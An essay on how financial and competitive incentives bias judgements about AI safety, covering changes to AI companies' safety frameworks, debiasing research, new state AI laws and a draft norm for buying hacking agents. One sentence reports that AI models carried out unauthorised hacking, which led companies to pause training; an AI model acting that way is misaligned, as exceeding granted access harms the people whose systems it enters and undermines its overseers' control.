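The vesting dates would be a good way to study how money affects employees' actions and beliefs. Employees join at different times, so at any time some have just received shares and others are about to. An anonymous survey could ask them how dangerous the company's models are and whether the company makes the world safer. If people tend to speak out or resign just after their shares vest, money affects when they act. If their private estimates also change then, money affects what they believe too. Mills notes that researchers who had earlier left other companies over safety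 had worked there for years, presumably long enough for their shares to vest. This is consistent with an effect on timing, but there are too few cases to establish one.

Companies could remove part of the conflict by paying cash instead of shares to the people who judge safety. Promising shares to charity helps less than it appears to, because a donor who expects the money to save lives still wants the shares to rise, and may feel better about wanting it. Cash doesn't remove other pressures, such as having friends who all work at the company or fearing the loss of an interesting job.

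The company's own costly decisions are also informative. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with taking bold stands, some of them expensive, and with a relatively strong safety culture that he still considers inadequate. A company can also back regulation sincerely and still prefer the version that suits it. Mowshowitz is lukewarm about a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had written, which would have overridden so many state laws that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

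### Reading the record of a company's safety rules

Several AI companies have published rules about what they will do when their models reach dangerous levels of ability. Such a rule requires no sacrifice from the company until one of its models comes close to the limit, so it is useful to compare the dated versions from before and after that point. Anyone can do this by asking which requirements the company loosened, how close its models were to triggering them, and whether it replaced them with anything equally strict.

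OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated models on a four-step scale in four areas of risk, and could release only those that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. The April 2025 version stopped tracking one of the areas, persuasion, and left it to other company policies. OpenAI's models had already reached medium for persuasion, one step below the level that would have blocked their release. OpenAI also wrote in the new version that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included announcing the change publicly and first checking that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, which would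 have crossed its high-risk threshold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of risk, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy dropped the promise to pause training on its own and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

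All these changes loosened a rule at about the time it began to matter. They may still have been right, because companies learn more about a risk as they get closer to it, and a rule from 2023 could easily be badly designed. A company's promise to stop may also achieve little if its rivals carry on, which is how companies in a competitive trap usually reason. But a company that was only correcting its mistakes should sometimes find that a rule was too weak, and tighten it when doing so hurts the company.

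The odds form of Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much such a record should count. Suppose that when rules begin to constrain a company, one that revises them impartially loosens them half the time, and one that revises them in its own interest loosens them 90% of the time. Loosening is then 1.8 times as likely from a self-interested company as from an impartial one. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three loosened rules should put the odds that the company is self-interested at 5.8 to 1, a probability of 85%, if the three decisions were independent. They probably weren't, because the same few people tend to make all of them, so the probability should be lower.

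The same calculation should include evidence against self-interest. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. Both companies took steps to pause training in the summer of 2026 while they investigated their models' unauthorised hacking. If a self-interested company would take such a costly step half as often as an impartial one, a single step would lower the odds of self-interest from 5.8 to 2.9, a probability of 74%. Readers who prefer other numbers should choose them before looking up the company's record.

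The security lead can use the same method on the vendor. Suppose the vendor checked every customer's identity two years ago and now checks only customers outside Europe. The lead can ask when the policy changed and how many sales the old one was blocking at the time.

Organisations that refuse AI can be examined in the same way, by checking whether their requirements get stricter as soon as a system meets them. A translators' association might say in 2024 that hospitals should not use machine translation until it makes no more errors than a qualified interpreter. If a system meets that standard and the association then also requires that patients prefer it to a human, the new requirement may be sensible, but the association should be able to explain why it wasn't in the original standard.

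## Writing adoption norms for people with a stake

An adoption norm has to work on people who would gain if it failed. The security lead wants the hacking agent, and the people who know enough to write rules for buying one mostly work for firms that want agents too. Research on biased judgement suggests which rules would still work when these people write and apply them. No experiment discussed here tested an AI adoption norm on professionals with money at stake, so every prediction in this table is an extrapolation.

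| Design choice | Bias it targets | Prediction | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limit before anyone knows the benefit | Picking standards that fit the wanted answer | Fixed limits hold better than words like "acceptable" | Hiring experiments |
| Show the harm without being asked | Wilful ignorance | More buyers weigh the harm, but many still buy | Games for a few dollars |
| Give the verdict to someone without a stake | Motivated reasoning | Works only if the buyer doesn't choose or pay the judge | Experiments on advisers and auditors |
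| Make compliance checkable | Vague promises and excuses | Naming an exact act works better than appealing to character | A tax game |
| Tie restraint to other people's restraint | Competitive pressure | Holds while members can see each other complying | Games with students |

### Setting the limit before the offer arrives

People who want a particular answer can choose the standard that produces it. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found this in three hiring experiments, published in 2005 as *Constructed Criteria*. Participants judged men and women for jobs that people associate with one sex, such as police chief. They decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred sex happened to have, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed themselves to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination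 disappeared.

A lead who has watched the vendor's demonstration could do the same. If the agent turns out to be fast but easy to steal, the lead may start to see speed as the most important quality in a hacking agent.

Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, review evidence that committing in advance also helps in other areas. In one savings programme, employees who agreed beforehand to save part of their pay more than tripled what they saved. Short formulas can also outperform open-ended judgement. In more than 100,000 American pretrial release decisions, a formula that used only age and earlier missed court dates predicted missed appearances better than the judges did. A norm with one or two numbers may therefore work better than a long list of factors, which lets a buyer stress the convenient ones. But the numbers have to predict the harm.

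People tend to loosen limits they set early once those limits start to constrain them, as AI companies did with their own safety thresholds. A group of firms could guard against this by applying any change only to purchases made at least a year after the vote, so that nobody could loosen the limit for a current deal. The firms would also have to wait a year to fix a badly chosen limit, and nobody has tested whether the delay works.

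### Putting the harm on the first page

People behave more generously when they see the consequences than when they have to look them up. A norm could therefore require every purchase memo to open with the vendor's record of thefts, above the price, so that the lead can't avoid the record by not asking for it.

Linh Vu, who led the meta-analysis on ignorance, suggests in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that heavy moral language may make people look away because it threatens their view of themselves. Vu says this idea needs more systematic testing, and proposes making the ethical option the default. In the running example, the order form could specify an isolated machine unless the buyer crosses it out.

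How a norm describes the harm may matter too. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money in a simple task, reported their earnings and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Most of them first made one of 21 promises to be honest. People who made no promise left 21.9% of the tax they owed unpaid. The figure was 13.0% after a promise stating that dishonest reports would reduce the money going to the Red Cross, and 19.0% after a promise stating that even small misreports add up across participants. The 19.0% was not reliably lower than the figure for people who made no promise.

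This is discouraging for anyone who hopes the N × c sum will persuade people by itself. The researchers didn't compare those two promises directly, and a promise differs from a line in a memo. Still, a norm-writer would do well to state who loses the money (for example, customers whose accounts criminals empty) as well as the total.

Showing the harm does little to stop a lead who already accepts it and would buy the AI anyway, like the parents who still paid for AI after being warned. A vendor can also hide the harm figure among thirty others, so the norm should limit the first page to two or three figures.

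### Giving the verdict to someone else

It would be easier to leave the decision with the lead and change how the lead thinks. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had people ask themselves whether they would have rated a study as highly if it had reached the opposite result. This reduced bias more than telling them to be fair.

Later results are weaker. A registered report from 2023 tested the instruction to consider the opposite, along with lessons about bias and information about social norms. None of the three significantly reduced bias in how people evaluated evidence, although the information about norms made them less selective about what they read. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) tested the instruction on a task closer to the lead's. Participants who had started from a high score for a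 supplier put their chance of using it again at 74%, compared with 68% among those who had also considered the opposite. That difference would not be significant in an ordinary two-sided test. Considering the opposite takes a minute and is worth doing, but under an adoption norm, saying "I considered the opposite" shouldn't count as evidence of a fair judgement.

#### Why disclosure is a poor substitute

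Many conflict-of-interest rules require only disclosure. The lead would tell the board about a bonus for cutting costs, and the board would allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can backfire. Student advisers examined jars of coins and suggested values to other students, who had seen each jar only briefly from about a metre away and earned money for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when those estimates were accurate, but others earned more when they were high.

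| What advisers were paid for | Did estimators know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16.48 |
| High estimates | No | $20.16 |
| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. According to the full results in Cain's dissertation, estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $4 more than those with unconflicted advisers, but the advice they received was nearly $8 higher. Disclosure therefore left estimators with less money and advisers with more. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and that misleading people felt fair once they had been warned. The second explanation is a form of moral licensing, which has a poor record in replications, but the advice got worse whatever the reason.

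Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers gained if the other person chose the worse of two prize draws. When advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after disclosure, but felt that rejecting it would accuse the adviser of corruption. A board may feel the same awkwardness about voting no when the lead discloses the bonus in person.

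People followed the bad advice less often when they could choose in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser. A second opinion helped people discount biased advice only under near-perfect conditions, when they received both opinions together, knew which of the two advisers had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was skewed.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. The objection is fair, because a lead who believes what the memo says gives the board no such signal. But Cain also ran several of the experiments that found harm, so readers should examine both sets of designs themselves.

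A norm should therefore let someone who gains nothing from the decision make it. Such a person can be hard to find. The specialists who test the firm's network understand the agent but would lose work to it. Leads at two friendly firms could review each other's purchases, but each would have a reason to go easy on the other. Who hires the reviewer matters, as it does with auditors, so the group of firms, not the buyer, should choose and pay the reviewer.

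### Asking for things a stranger could check

People who write norms like pledges because they cost nothing. A 2012 paper in a leading journal gave pledges scientific support, reporting that people were more honest when they signed an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In one of its studies, 37% of participants who signed at the top exaggerated their score on a set of puzzles, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom.

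Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, tested the idea in six studies with 5,794 people and found no effect, even in a close repeat of the puzzle study with 1,235 participants. The team included all five people who wrote the 2012 paper. They also reexamined the original field study of 13,488 car-insurance customers and found that the two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed, so the random assignment had apparently failed.

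The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, according to Many Co-Authors, a site that collects information about disputed papers. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), a post on the research-checking blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons present evidence that someone fabricated the insurance data and someone else tampered with the puzzle data. The blog has since reported evidence of fraud in an influential study of students' deadlines. Axt and To seem to cite that study, among others, in favour of committing in advance, but the hiring experiments don't depend on it.

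A promise may still help if it names the act. In the tax game, the most effective promise was to give honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". Participants who made it left 11.6% of the tax unpaid, compared with 17.9% for a promise that began "I am an honest person", which was not reliably better than no promise. The ranking is uncertain, because no wording clearly beat the plainest promise once Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers who proposed the promises were also poor at guessing which would work best, so people writing norms should be wary of relying on their intuition.

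The game measured deliberate lying, but a motivated lead can sincerely promise to "assess the risks responsibly" and then buy the agent. If the norm instead requires the agent to stay disconnected from every network except during a test, an inspector who has never met the lead can check whether the firm complies.

People can satisfy a checkable rule without serving its purpose. A vendor can meet a rule to verify its buyers by collecting a passport scan from every customer, even if nobody looks at the scans. The number of buyers it turned away last year is a better test, though a vendor could turn away a few harmless ones to raise that number.

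### Restraint that depends on other people's

Many people will restrain themselves if others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr measured this in an experiment published in 2001, with 44 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so contributing one cost the giver 0.6 and earned the group 1.6 in total. The students stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. Half gave more when others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing whatever the others did.

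Even the students who were willing to contribute tended to give a little less than the rest of their group. Suppose everyone starts at 20 tokens and then gives 90% of the group's average from the previous round. Contributions fall to about 12 tokens after five rounds and 7 after ten, although nobody in the group is purely selfish. A norm that requires firms to be "as careful as current industry practice" could weaken in the same way. A fixed requirement gives firms a standard that doesn't drop when others do less, though no one has tested this with AI purchases.

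Suppose an industry group has 40 firms. Eight will follow a norm whatever happens, 20 will follow it if at least 12 firms do, and 12 never will. Without any coordination, only the first eight will follow it. But if the norm binds nobody until 12 firms have signed, the 20 waiting firms can sign without the risk of being nearly alone, and 28 firms end up following it. The outcome also depends on what members can see. If the 20 believe that only ten firms are complying, they will stop, even if 28 are.

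#### How many people it takes to change a norm

Damon Centola and colleagues tested tipping points in 2018 with 194 people in ten online groups. Pairs of members earned money when they gave the same name to a face in a photograph, and each group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added people who always used one alternative name. Groups switched to the new name when these people made up at least 25% of members and kept the old one otherwise.

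A committed quarter of firms is unlikely to change how an industry buys AI. In the naming game, everyone wanted to match and neither name was more profitable, whereas refusing an AI agent costs a firm money. A firm therefore has no reason to follow a committed minority unless it already cares about the harm or the minority can penalize it, for example by refusing to hire suppliers that break the norm.

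James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied a harder case in 2021, in which a group's established choice became worse for its members but anyone who deviated paid a penalty. A simple threshold model correctly predicted 96% of the time whether a group would abandon that choice. Many groups kept it. Helping members see that they would all benefit from changing made change more likely. This supports publishing how many firms would back a norm before asking any of them to sign it.

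### The social cost of holding back

People who restrain themselves for moral reasons can annoy those who don't. In 2012 Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat eaters what words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave negative ones. In a second study, meat eaters rated vegetarians less favourably after thinking about how vegetarians judged them. An earlier experiment by Monin and others found that people who had gone along with a racially biased task disliked someone who refused it, but people who had only watched did not. Reassuring participants about their own morals reduced this dislike.

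Practitioners who expect such a reaction may keep quiet. In a 2022 study by Jan Willem Bolderdijk and Gert Cornelissen, vegetarians and vegans were reluctant to state their preferences among meat eaters. If security leads who refuse careless vendors also keep quiet, refusal will look rarer than it is, and firms that want to see others comply first will keep waiting.

Most of the evidence about AI concerns people who use it, not people who refuse. In four experiments with 4,439 participants, published in 2025, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people judged employees who used AI as lazier and less competent than employees who had other kinds of help. In some workplaces, the social cost may therefore fall on the person who adopts AI. It may shift towards refusers as use spreads, but these experiments can't show that. Some scientists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues gave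 ethical reasons for not using AI, but the survey doesn't show how their coworkers treat them.

A norm can make refusing easier by making it routine. A lead who says "this vendor doesn't meet the theft limit" doesn't judge a colleague who bought from it last year, as they would by saying "I won't be part of this." In workplace research, Wellman and others (2016) found that people react worse to moral objections from junior staff than from those with authority. The rule should therefore come from the head of the department, so that a junior analyst who applies it is following policy and not making a personal protest.

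### Laws that bind the largest developers

New York, California and Illinois have turned parts of these designs into law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California requirements, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois audits.

| Law | Main requirements | Bias it addresses | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | Changing standards quietly; staff keeping quiet about bad news | Each company writes its own framework |
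| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Avoiding bad news, or taking time to find a comfortable account of it | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Motivated judgement of one's own product | Auditors may favour a company that chooses and pays them |

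The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company with exactly that revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 17 hours of revenue. A company that had convinced itself an incident was minor would hardly notice the fine, though it might care more about the publicity.

Binding rules, unlike voluntary norms, mean that a developer that reports incidents promptly doesn't have to worry that a large rival will gain by hiding its own, because the law requires both to report. This reduces the competitive pressure to hide incidents, but not the pressure to build stronger models, since none of the requirements in the table caps a model's abilities.

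These laws also leave out most diffuse harm. California's defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The theft in the running example would cost 200 million euros, far below that threshold, and a loss of five cents for each of 10 million people is even further below it. The laws don't cover what the security lead should buy, either. Voluntary norms have to fill these gaps. They can change faster than laws, but firms can ignore them.

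### A one-page norm for hacking agents

The lead's industry group of 40 firms might adopt the norms below. The numbers are illustrative, and a lawyer should read the draft before the group adopts them, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing whom to buy from.

1. This norm covers any software that can break into a network without a person approving each step.
2. Members buy only from vendors with at most one stolen copy per 3,000 customer-years. Add one to the number of thefts the vendor reports, in case it missed some.
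3. The purchase memo opens with three figures, above the price: reported thefts, buyers the vendor turned away last year, and hours needed to disable a stolen copy.
4. Before the firm discusses the price, a reviewer from another member firm decides whether the vendor meets clause 2. The group picks the reviewer by lot and pays a flat fee.
5. The agent stays disconnected from every network except during a test. The group inspects one member in five each year without notice.
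6. Clauses 2 to 4 take effect once 12 firms have signed. Clause 5 applies to each firm from the day it signs.
7. Any change to the limit in clause 2, in either direction, applies only to purchases made at least a year after the vote.
8. A firm that turns down an agent which meets this norm records its reasons for the group, as a buyer does.

The vendor that reported one theft in 6,000 customer-years just passes clause 2, because counting one more theft than it reported gives a rate of one in 3,000, which is the limit. At that rate, the expected loss from theft would be about 67,000 euros a year. Adding 100,000 for future versions brings the harm to about 167,000, which is below the lead's saving of 200,000. The vendor with twelve thefts fails. A new vendor with no thefts needs 3,000 customer-years to pass. This protects buyers but also suits established vendors, who may lobby for the clause.

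A member who badly wants an agent, or badly wants to avoid one, could read each clause like this:

| Clause | How a motivated reader gets round it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A person clicks 'approve all' at the start, so it isn't covered." | Count one approval for many steps as none |
| 2 | The vendor counts only thefts that the police confirmed, or renames the product to clear its record | Count any use by someone the vendor didn't sell to, and keep the record with the company |
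| 3 | The memo says "figure not available" | Treat a missing figure as a failure |
| 4 | The lead rings the reviewer to "give some context" | Send only a written file, with the vendor's name removed |
| 5 | The firm declares a test that lasts all year | Write down each test's start and end, at most 14 days apart |
| 6 | The firm buys the week before the twelfth signature | Apply clauses 2 to 4 when the contract comes up for renewal |
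| 7 | Members call a looser limit a "clarification" | Treat it as a change if any vendor that failed would now pass |
| 8 | A firm that refuses writes only "ongoing concerns" | Require a harm estimate and the evidence that would change it |

Most of these evasions keep the rule but change what a word in it means, so the reader can still feel honest. The people who wrote the norm have trouble spotting them because they know what they meant. Before adopting the draft, the group could give it to a few leads who want an agent and pay them for every way they find to buy one that satisfies the text but defeats its purpose. It could also pay the testing specialists for every way they find to use the draft to block a purchase that should go through.
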